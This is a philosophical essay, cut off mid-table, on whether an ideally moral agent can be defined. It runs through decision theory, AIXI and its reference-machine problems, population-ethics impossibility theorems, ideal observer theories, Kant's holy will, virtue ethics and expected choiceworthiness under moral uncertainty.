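# Whether an ideally moral agent can be defined, and the objection from a buggy utility function

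## What defines an ideally rational agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, usually a person. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers have used the theory to describe an ideally rational agent, one whose beliefs and choices perfectly meet a set of formal standards. No such agent exists, but the description is useful as a standard of comparison, like the frictionless plane in mechanics.

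These standards concern how beliefs and preferences fit together, not what the preferences are about, a distinction that goes back to David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the theory "a minimal account of rationality" and sets aside the question of which values are appropriate. An ideally rational agent may care most about relieving suffering, or about owning every postage stamp ever printed. The stamp collector wants money as a means and stamps for their own sake. Philosophers call what someone values for its own sake a final value, and decision theory covers how agents pursue their final values, whatever those are.

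An ideally moral agent could be defined by analogy, as one that meets the standards of morality as fully as an ideally rational agent meets those of decision theory. But decision theory doesn't specify what an agent should value, so the definition would have to. According to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, there is a fact about what the agent should value. Even a realist faces the objection from a buggy utility function. An agent's utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that guides its choices, might contain a flaw, and the agent would use that same function to judge whether to keep it. The agent would therefore decide to keep the flawed function, and perfect rationality would give it no reason to reconsider.

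The strength of the objection depends on whether perfect rationality includes anything that could correct flawed values.

### Beliefs, utilities and choices

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Agents seldom know which outcome an act will bring, so the theory works with expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, then add up the products. For an act A,

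EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. On the orthodox view, a rational agent chooses an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a long walk and an umbrella, and gives two utility functions for the same walk. Suppose one belongs to Ada and the other to Ben.

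| Outcome | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, with nothing to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |

Both walkers put the chance of rain at 60 per cent. For Ada, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. For Ben, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he leaves it. They agree about the chance of rain and the order of the three outcomes, but differ in how much worse it is to get wet than to carry an umbrella. Ada will carry one whenever rain is more likely than not, Ben only when its chance exceeds two thirds, and the forecast falls between those thresholds. Neither has made a mistake. Someone who thinks Ben is foolish to risk getting wet may be right, but decision theory doesn't support that criticism.

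The agent also needs a way to arrive at probabilities such as Ben's 60 per cent for rain. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence, and Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising them. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose Ben sees the barometer drop, which happens before 80 per cent of rainy walks and 20 per cent of dry ones. The products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for rain and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for no rain, so the revised probability of rain is 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86 per cent. That is above Ben's threshold, so he goes back for the umbrella.

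Ben's choice changed because his beliefs did, while his utilities stayed exactly where they were. The theory has a rule for moving probabilities in response to evidence and no matching rule for utilities. (People do change their minds about what matters, of course. The standard formalism just has no account of when they ought to.)

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

It is fair to ask why preferences should come with numbers at all. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, gave the classic answer in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible prizes with a known probability for each, and asked what would follow if those preferences met four conditions:

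- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, then mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both does not reverse the order.

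They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The mathematics is not in doubt, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the construction with a holiday example. An agent likes Amsterdam least, Cardiff most and Bangkok in between. By continuity, some gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff is just as good to the agent as a sure trip to Bangkok. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and that gamble gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. This number measures how much risk of Amsterdam the agent would accept for a chance at Cardiff.

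The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Starting from 1 and 5 instead would put Bangkok at 4, and the new function would be u′ = 4u + 1. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero, so utility is said to be unique up to positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they have different zeros and degree sizes but measure the same temperatures. Ada and Ben have different preferences because no such formula turns her numbers into his, as carrying the umbrella is halfway up her scale and a third of the way up his.

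Since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, the numbers cannot be compared between people. Two travellers can share every preference about the three cities even though one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three. Defining the moral agent as the one who maximises the sum of everybody's utility therefore requires a common scale, which the theorem does not supply.

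The theorem also does not restrict what the prizes are. If three atrocities replaced the three cities and the agent ranked the worst of them highest, every step of the proof would still hold. The theorem constructs the function u to summarise preferences the agent already has, so u cannot serve as an independent reason for having them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage later derived them. In his 1954 theorem, the agent chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on unknown states of the world. From a longer list of axioms, Savage derived both a utility function and a unique probability function. One can therefore infer an agent's beliefs as well as its desires from a sufficiently rich pattern of choices, although the pattern has to include some odd acts, such as one that brings total bliss even in states where a meteor has wiped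 out humanity.

### Money pumps

A well-known defence of the axioms is that agents who violate them can end up worse off by their own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example from 1955. A dean has offered an academic a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The academic prefers C to A because it pays much better, B to C because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean charges 20 dollars a swap. The academic pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and has lost 60 dollars, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again.

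The obvious reply is that the academic should see this coming. In a simpler case, only the last swap carries a fee and he knows all the offers in advance. He can then work out that if he trades C for B, he will go on to pay to trade B for A. That would leave him with A minus the fee, which he likes less than C. So he swaps A for C, stops there, and loses nothing.

A different order of offers avoids this problem. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the academic holds A and faces up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the sequence. He is first offered the chance to keep A for a small fee. If he declines, he is offered B, and if he declines that too, he is offered C. He reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C over A. Declining the middle offer would therefore get him C, and since he prefers B to C, he would take B. Declining the first offer would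 therefore get him B, and since he prefers A minus a small fee to B, he pays the fee. He does so even though he knows all the offers in advance and could keep A for free by declining all three.

An agent that can be money-pumped is irrational because it ends up with something it ranks below an option it had all along. As Gustafsson points out, there is nothing irrational about losing money if you don't care about money. The argument is powerful against cyclic preferences, but it doesn't determine which preference should change. The academic can break the cycle by caring less about salary or by caring less about prestige. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that values atrocities, as long as it ranks its options consistently.

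Not everyone thinks these arguments defend all four axioms. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something that is almost a money pump for continuity. Some critics hold that a resolute agent could avoid being money-pumped by making a plan and sticking to it, whatever its later preferences, but Gustafsson rejects this.

The academic has another way out, which I think bears more directly on the question of values. They could insist that "A minus a fee, when A was free" is a different outcome from plain "A minus a fee", and a worse one.

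If agents could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, every sequence of choices would satisfy the axioms and count as rational. Gustafsson therefore adds a principle that treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. So even this very formal account has to assume something about what an agent may reasonably care about, though the assumption is far too weak to forbid cruelty.

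### The complaint that people are not like this

Real people break the axioms, and some of the violations look sensible. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the most famous case in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people now choose the gamble that pays $2,500.

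No utility function fits both answers. Cancel what the options in each pair have in common, and the preference for certain money requires

0.34 · u(2,400) > 0.33 · u(2,500) + 0.01 · u(0),

while the other preference requires the same inequality the other way round.

The opening poster in *Against utility functions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that utility functions are at best an occasionally useful metaphor in human ethics, and at worst lead people who think they know their own utility function to do bizarre things with it. One commenter accepts the danger but wants to keep the concept, because without utility functions there is no expected utility to maximise, and so no definition of ideal rationality in the pursuit of ends. A participant in a related thread, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, defends the concept in much the same way, arguing that prospect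 theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses, does better in experiments, but that utility theory describes what people can coherently value on reflection.

As an answer to the descriptive complaint, this seems right. People's arithmetic mistakes in shops are not evidence against arithmetic. But the Allais case also supports a harder complaint, made by another commenter in the first thread, that the axioms may be wrong because many intelligent people stand by their choices after someone has shown them the conflict. This complaint disputes the standard itself, and both sides argue partly from what seems reasonable. Independence seems compelling as an abstract principle, but so do the specific Allais choices that violate it. The definition of rationality therefore relies partly on intuitions too, so anyone who dismisses moral intuitions for being only intuitions has the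 same reason to doubt it.

### AIXI, a complete formal agent

The agents discussed so far choose from a few options. A fuller ideal would learn about an unknown world from scratch and act well in it over a lifetime. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his introduction to the theory, presents AIXI as an extension of Ray Solomonoff's universal theory of prediction to an agent that acts.

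AIXI proceeds in steps. At each step it performs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know which environment it is in. An environment, for this purpose, is a rule that gives the probability of any sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions, and AIXI starts with some credence in every environment that a computer program could generate. Simpler environments get more. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment ν, its prior weight is

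w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

so each extra bit halves the weight. Averaging all the environments by these weights produces a single mixture, ξ, for which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a compact definition:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Here the a's are actions, the e's are percepts, and the sum runs over all the environments. Bayesian updating is built in, since environments that gave low probability to what AIXI has actually seen lose weight in later predictions. AIXI is then the policy π (a complete plan for what to do after any history) that maximises

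Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards discounted. This is expected utility again, with a universal prior in the place of P and reward in the place of U.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes it as more of a formal definition than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as a definition, treating AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight.

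AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of its percept, so whoever designs the reward signal determines what AIXI pursues. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a utility function over entire histories, which the agent maximises. For an optimal policy to exist, this function must be continuous, which means roughly that differences in the very distant future have little effect on the total. Continuity is a purely mathematical condition. If rewards run from 0 to 1, replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns the best possible outcome into the worst, but the resulting agent is just as well defined.

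### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on its programming language. The weights w(ν) therefore depend on the choice of reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) relative to which program length is measured. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter hoped that the optimality theorems would extend to agents and yield a "universal (parameterless) model of an optimal rational agent".

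They do not carry over. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed reference machines on which AIXI goes badly wrong. One of these machines produces what they call the indifference prior, for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. This prior gives equal weight to every possible way of scrambling the agent's actions, so what the agent expects to see no longer depends on what it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

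Their dogmatic prior is more instructive. It starts with any computable policy π, however poor, and an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The prior gives this hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. The two make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π, so observations can't change their relative weights, and the probability of hell for deviators stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent when ε = 0.01. Deviating is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01, so following π is the only optimal action whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from it.

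Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will follow π and collect about a third of the available reward, while random guessing would collect half. The agent updates its beliefs and maximises expected reward correctly throughout, but its prior keeps it from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it.

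The choice of machine also undermines the standards by which AIXI counted as ideal. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter test based on another (in a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid"). On a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there is some computable environment that gives it high reward and its rivals low reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

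Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that rules them out. One proposal is to admit only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, with few extra bits. But with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only seven extra bits, and the proposal still requires someone to choose the standard machine. Hutter's 2012 retrospective allows "any reasonable U" as the reference machine, so the choice depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable".

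Extra exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that additions such as Thompson sampling alleviate the failure to converge on optimal behaviour. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But an agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible, and Leike and Hutter observe that one exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Whether exploration is worth the risk depends on the stakes, and therefore on the utility function.

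### A schema with open places

Decision theory, then, defines a schema in which an agent starts with a prior, updates it on the evidence, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility under its utility function. The schema leaves the prior and the utility function unspecified, so two ideally rational agents can act in opposite ways in the same situation. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a short reference page by a group that studies the structure of agents, reaches a similar view by dividing an agent into its values, its model of the world and its planning. Each part has its own ideal version, and Dovetail expects no single ideal agent to emerge.

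Even the instruction to maximise expected utility is contested, and Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A predictor offers an agent two boxes. The open box contains 1,000 dollars. The closed box contains a million dollars if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and count utility in dollars. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, so taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. Causal decision theory holds the contents of the closed box fixed, since the agent's choice can no longer affect them, so taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever the closed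 box contains. The two theories use the same formula for expected utility but interpret P(o given A) differently.

Other critics question the formula itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Each has prompted alternative theories. The definition of an ideally rational agent, which serves as the model for defining an ideally moral one, is therefore less settled than it first appears. A definition of the ideally moral agent could reasonably leave some disputes open too.

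A definition of an ideally moral agent, however, would have to specify the utility function, since that is where the moral content would go. The philosopher John Broome reads utility as a measure of objective betterness instead of personal preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nothing in expected utility theory rules this out. On Broome's reading there is a correct utility function, and the difficulty is saying what it is.

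## Candidate definitions of an ideally moral agent

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes a moral agent as, roughly, something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. A moral agent in this sense need not be good, so most murderers qualify, but toddlers don't because they lack moral concepts. An ideally moral agent would perfectly exercise the ability to act from moral reasons. Philosophers have described several figures who might fit this definition, usually for some other purpose.

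Three questions help to compare the candidate definitions. The first is whether the definition explains morality or relies on a moral term that still needs explaining. For example, "an agent that always does what is right" is a correct description, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is right. The second is whether the definition settles what the agent would do in a given situation. The third is whether people who fall short of the ideal can use the definition to decide what to do. None of the candidates does well on all three.

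### A rational agent with the correct utility function

The shortest definition takes the schema from decision theory, which leaves the prior and the utility function open, and fills in the morally correct utility function. This is circular, because the definition uses the notion it was supposed to explain. Naming a specific function, such as the sum of everyone's welfare, would remove the circularity. But the definition would then be a moral theory, and anyone who rejected the theory would reject the definition.

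The correct utility function doesn't determine what the agent does either, because the agent's actions also depend on its prior. An agent that valued exactly the right things but had something like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior would stick to a harmful policy, convinced that every alternative was worse. The definition also doesn't help someone who doesn't know which utility function is correct.

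It also assumes that morality can take the form of a utility function, but much of ordinary morality consists of duties and prohibitions. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) uses the Ten Commandments to show the difficulty. The commandments require people to remember the Sabbath and forbid them to covet a neighbour's wife, but they don't give the numerical values or the ranking of breaches that a utility function must have.

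One can try to write a utility function that reproduces the prohibition on murder. Suppose Ada can stop two murders only by committing one. A function that subtracts the same amount for every murder favours committing it, which the prohibition forbids. The function could subtract more for murders that Ada commits herself, but it would then favour one murder by Ada today if that stopped her from committing two next week, which is also forbidden. So the function has to give extra weight specifically to murders that Ada commits now. Philosophers call this kind of repair consequentialising, and it can reproduce a very wide range of moral verdicts if the outcomes are described in enough detail, including who acts and when. But another agent would then need a different function, and Ada would need a new one next week. No single utility function is correct for every agent at every moment, so the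 moral content is in the rule that generates these functions.

Prohibitions without exceptions are even harder to represent with a utility function. Take a judge who thinks that nothing could justify punishing an innocent person. She ranks punishing the guilty first, punishing nobody second and punishing the innocent last. The continuity condition then requires some chance of guilt, short of certainty, at which convicting is as good as acquitting. If convicting a guilty defendant is worth 1, convicting an innocent one −99 and acquitting 0, that chance is 99 per cent. The judge rejects every such figure, so no utility function represents her preferences. As a result, she never convicts anyone, since evidence is never perfect. If she accepts a figure instead, she gives up the claim that nothing could justify the risk. Decision theory gives little reason to reject the stricter judge's preferences,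 because continuity is the one axiom for which Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump.

### Impossibility theorems about populations

Even if we set duties aside and rank outcomes only by how well people's lives go, the ranking is difficult when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Population ethics studies this problem. If we rank outcomes by total welfare, any population of very happy people is worse than a large enough population with lives barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking by average welfare avoids it but has a worse consequence. If there are 1,000 people at welfare level 100, adding a million people at level 90 lowers the average to about 90, while adding one horribly tortured person at level −1,000 lowers it only to about 99. Ranked by average welfare, adding the tortured person is therefore better.

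Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that the trouble isn't confined to those two formulas. The simplest theorem has four conditions, all of which assume that other things are equal:

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
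- Dominance addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off, and new people with positive welfare join them, the result is no worse.
- Inequality aversion: choose any high, middle and low level of welfare. For any group at the high level there is some larger group at the low level such that giving everyone in both groups the middle level would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

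Each condition sounds modest, but together they produce a contradiction. Suppose the excellent population in the quality condition is 1,000 people at level 100, and levels up to 3 count as very low. By dominance addition, raising the thousand to 101 and adding a million people at level 1 makes the outcome no worse. Giving all 1,001,000 people level 2 instead improves total welfare, average welfare and equality, and by inequality aversion the result is at least as good again, assuming that a million is a large enough group. By egalitarian dominance, raising everyone to level 3 is strictly better. A huge population at level 3 is therefore better than the original thousand at level 100, which the quality condition rules out.

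Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives, for example by allocating scarce medical care, should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. The alternatives he proposes include a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and a probability distribution over several complete rankings. He proves that a partial ordering must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. He considers several ways an agent could respond to two unranked outcomes, including doing nothing, choosing at random, asking a human and doing research to break the tie, but he doesn't think any of them is ideal.

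The theorem rules out a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies all four conditions, but not a correct ranking that violates one of them. It therefore proves less about an ideally moral agent than Eckersley's subtitle ("why your AGI should not have a utility function") might suggest. Some philosophers, for example, accept the Repugnant Conclusion and so reject the quality condition. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to adopt one of these conclusions explicitly, given how uncertain everyone is and how little political agreement there is. That is a good reason for designers to be careful, but an ideally moral agent might know which condition is false, and then it could have a utility function.

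### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth described someone who judges well, rather than someone who acts well, and defined moral terms by that person's reactions. To call an act wrong, for example, is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Ben-Moshe quotes the general form of this definition in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. Firth gave the observer six properties.

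- Omniscience about non-ethical facts: the observer knows everything except which acts are right or wrong. Moral knowledge would make the definition circular.
- Omnipercipience: the observer can imagine all these facts vividly and at once, including what a policy is like for each person it affects.
- Disinterestedness: the observer has no stake in the outcome and no bias towards any particular person or group.
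- Dispassionateness: the observer has no emotions directed at particular people or things, such as jealousy or personal love.
- Consistency: the observer always reacts in the same way to the same act.
- Normality: in every other respect the observer is like an ordinary human being.

Firth deliberately left out love and compassion because he thought these virtues may make someone a better person without making them a better judge (quoted in Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). He thought that whatever they add to someone's judgement comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

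This is doubtful. An observer could know exactly how much a prisoner is suffering, have nothing to gain either way, and still not care. Presumably the requirement of normality rules this out by giving the observer ordinary human sympathy. But ordinary people differ in temperament. One observer might respond more strongly to the prisoner's suffering and another to the victim's demand for punishment, and both could satisfy the whole list. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's view that if ideal observers agree about only some moral issues, the theory leads to a position between objectivism and relativism.

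Campbell restores benevolence. His observer is properly informed, rational and benevolent, with the simplest psychology that allows for those three traits. Campbell defines benevolence as an impartial final care for the welfare of conscious creatures. This observer gives much more definite answers. Campbell arrives at a form of utilitarianism that includes the Repugnant Conclusion, and he thinks we should embrace that conclusion. Critics have called additions of this kind viciously circular, but the charge seems too strong against Campbell, because he defines benevolence in terms of welfare, not goodness. Still, someone who thinks that honesty or desert matters for its own sake will ask why the observer doesn't care about those too, and it is hard to see how Campbell could reply without a moral argument.

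It may also be hard to know what an ideal observer would say. Firth accepted that any plausible description of one would be "a partial description of God", and critics such as Linda Zagzebski object that people can't imagine how such a being would respond. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers that Firth offered a standard of rightness, not a procedure for reaching decisions. People don't need to be omniscient to predict that an ideal observer would condemn torture, just as they don't need echolocation to predict what a bat will do. They can use any method that works, including asking others to point out biases they can't see in themselves. Kawall sees no reason to take seriously the possibility that the observer's verdict on a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri.

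The reply works well for torture but less well for the questions people want guidance on, such as whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, because each side will predict that the observer shares its view.

Ben-Moshe prefers a less godlike observer, and finds one in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought that people learn to see themselves through the eyes of others. They then notice that real onlookers are often misinformed or have something to gain, so they imagine an impartial spectator who is well informed and has nothing to gain. In Ben-Moshe's reading, this happens in two stages. In the first, a slaveholding society might have a spectator who weighs the interests of all slaveholders fairly but ignores the slaves. In the second, a universal spectator represents any person, and so takes account of everyone the act affects.

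People can carry out the first stage, which is an advantage over Firth's definition. The second stage depends on Ben-Moshe's claim that limiting concern to one's own society would be arbitrary. Most readers will agree, but a slaveholder would call the limit reasonable, and Ben-Moshe needs a way to show that the slaveholder is wrong without assuming the moral conclusion.

### Whether an omniscient agent can decide anything

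Firth's observer knows all the non-ethical facts, and these include facts about what the observer itself will do. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that an agent with this knowledge would have nothing left to decide. He is mainly concerned with theories that explain all reasons for action by what one's own idealised self would choose or advise. In its refined form the argument has three premises:

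1. If an agent is certain that it will do something, and the certainty doesn't come from its own deliberation, it cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent has this kind of certainty about everything it will do.

It follows that no agent is both omniscient and perfectly rational. The qualification about deliberation matters because people often know what they will do from having decided to do it, and this knowledge is harmless. An omniscient agent would also know its future from the state of its brain and the laws of nature.

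Baker thinks the agent can't simply change its mind. Suppose it will tell the truth tomorrow and is therefore certain of this today. It can't rationally revise a certainty, and it can't coherently decide to lie while it is certain both that it will tell the truth and that telling the truth depends on its deciding to. Lying is therefore outside its power, even if nothing in the world prevents it, and the agent has to reason like a fatalist.

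The most promising response is to have the agent set aside its self-knowledge while it deliberates, as a teacher marking essays sets aside what she knows about her students' taste in music. Baker replies that setting knowledge aside is rational only when the knowledge is irrelevant or misleading, and if the ideal agent's choices define what counts as a reason, nothing is irrelevant before the agent chooses. He compares the agent to an archer, who does well to aim into the wind unless the bull's-eye is defined as wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

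As Baker allows, a theory that defines only morality has more options. It can assume that some reasons exist independently of the ideal agent and use them to justify ignoring the self-predictions, since an agent that ignores them is more likely to reach the right answer. Baker explicitly leaves Firth's theory aside. Firth's observer also has the advantage that it only has to react to acts, and a reaction needn't be a decision.

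An ideally moral agent has to make decisions, so it may be better to drop the requirement that it be omniscient. Baker thinks lowering the standard may be the best way forward, but he sees a drawback. An agent could know less about itself, give up deliberate control over its motives, or deliberate in spite of what it knows, and these three imperfect agents might give conflicting advice. He imagines an army of demons that someone can defeat only by drinking a potion that would make them ideal. An adviser who can't predict what an ideal person would do can't say whether to drink it. The case is far-fetched, but anyone deciding whether to accept a position of power has a similar problem. Decision theory already has a simpler standard, choosing well given the evidence one has, and Baker's argument doesn't count against an ideally moral agent of that kind.

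### The holy will

Immanuel Kant's ideal moral agent has a holy will, which he describes in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as one that by its own nature always agrees with the moral law. Kant concludes that "ought" does not apply to such a will, because it has no inclinations that could conflict with the law. Human beings do have such inclinations, so they experience the law as a command.

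Whether this definition presupposes morality depends on where the law comes from. Kant thought that reason alone supplies it. His best-known formulation of the law is to act only on a maxim that you could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy, such as "I will make false promises when I need money". If everyone followed this policy, nobody would believe such promises, and making them would be pointless. In Kant's view, a perfectly rational will is also morally perfect, and the stamp collector who makes false promises to get stamps is irrational even if his preferences are consistent. Kant means more by "rational" than decision theorists do, and his definition avoids circularity only if reason alone does supply the moral law.

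Applying the test is difficult because one act can fall under many maxims. A lie told to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding fails under the maxim "I will lie when it suits me" but seems to pass under a maxim that permits lying only in such cases. Kant denied that one may lie even then. Kawall mentions this problem in defence of Firth, and notes that Kantians also struggle to say how to treat people as ends when their interests conflict.

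The holy will is an odd model for people with ordinary weaknesses. Kant held that finite beings can only progress endlessly toward holiness. A man with a violent temper may have a duty to leave the room during an argument, even though a being with a holy will would have no reason to leave.

### The fully virtuous agent

Virtue ethicists define the ideal by character. Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) holds that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. This would be circular if a virtue were just a disposition to act rightly, but Hursthouse defines the virtues as the character traits a human being needs in order to flourish. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), a dissertation that tries to combine virtue theory with an ideal observer, describes this pair of definitions as common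 among virtue theorists and rejects it.

One reason for doubt is that some bad people seem to flourish. A ruthless businessman may have good health, loyal friends and a long, happy retirement. A virtue ethicist can insist that he isn't really flourishing. But if the only evidence for this is his ruthlessness, the definition of flourishing already contains a moral judgement.

Virtuous people may also differ from one another. Ben-Moshe quotes Adam Smith's observation that manners that would be highly esteemed in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and that spending that looked stingy in a Polish nobleman would look extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. If full virtue varies this way, the definition permits different acts in the same situation. That seems acceptable for manners and household budgets but much less so for slavery, so the virtue ethicist has to say how far virtue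 can vary.

This candidate is easier to use in practice than the earlier ones, because people can watch someone they admire and ask her advice. But they can't always copy her. The philosopher Robert Johnson describes a habitual liar who is trying to reform and writes down every lie he tells. This seems right, but a virtuous person would never do it because she would have no lies to record. Kawall considers a version that handles this case by making an act right if and only if an unimpaired, omniscient, virtuous observer would deem it right. Such an observer can approve of the liar's record without needing to keep one herself. But this definition uses both "virtuous" and "right", which brings it back towards the circularity Hursthouse was trying to avoid.

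### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

All four of these ideals are free of moral doubt. A different proposal accepts that an agent may not know which moral theory is true, and asks how it should act in the meantime. The approach that Makins discusses, which William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Krister Bykvist have defended, treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about the weather. Each moral theory T gives each option A a number, its choiceworthiness c(A, T). The agent has a credence P(T) in each theory and picks the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

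EC(A) = Σ P(T) · c(A, T),

where the sum runs over the theories.

In Makins's example, a lottery winner wants to give her money away and can't decide between her close relatives and Malaria Consortium, an effective charity. She has some credence in an impartial theory and more in a theory that stresses special obligations to family.

| Theory | Credence | Malaria Consortium | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
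| Impartial | 0.4 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Family-oriented | 0.6 | 40 | 60 |

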